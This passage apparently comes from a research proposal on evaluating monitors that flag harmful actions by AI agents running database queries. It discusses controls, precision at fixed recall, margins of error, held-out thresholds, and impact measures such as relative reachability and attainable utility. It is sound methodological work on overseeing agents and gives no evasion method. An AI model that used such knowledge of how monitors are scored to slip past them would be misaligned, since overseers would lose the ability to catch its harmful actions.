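The shuffled scores are a control. If random warnings also reduce the damage an agent causes, as the results from Zhao and colleagues suggest they might, the benefit comes from the interruptions. The log should also contain matched pairs, such as the same database join run on an idle server and on a busy one, a design Cong and colleagues used for office work.

The researchers should compare precision at a fixed recall. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and each method must catch 80 of the harmful ones. A method that flags 400 actions has a precision of 20%, while one that flags 8,000 has 1%. If most of the harmful actions are reads, a type rule would have to flag most reads to catch 80, so its precision would again be close to the base rate. The researchers should also report results for delay, money and lasting loss separately, because a method could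 reach high overall recall while missing every case of one kind of harm.

With 100 harmful actions, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. The researchers should also set each method's threshold using queries that are not in the final test. In SafeLoad's data, more than 90% of queries had the same plan features as another query, so a learned method could do well just by recognizing repeated features.

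The researchers could score the impact measures twice, once with the true consequences from the replays and once with forecasts, to address the objection that measures and models are different things. If relative reachability gave the production join a low score even with the true consequences, its definition would have to change, because better forecasts wouldn't help. If attainable utility with customers' goals did well with the true consequences but poorly with forecasts, its definition would be adequate and the forecasts would need to improve.
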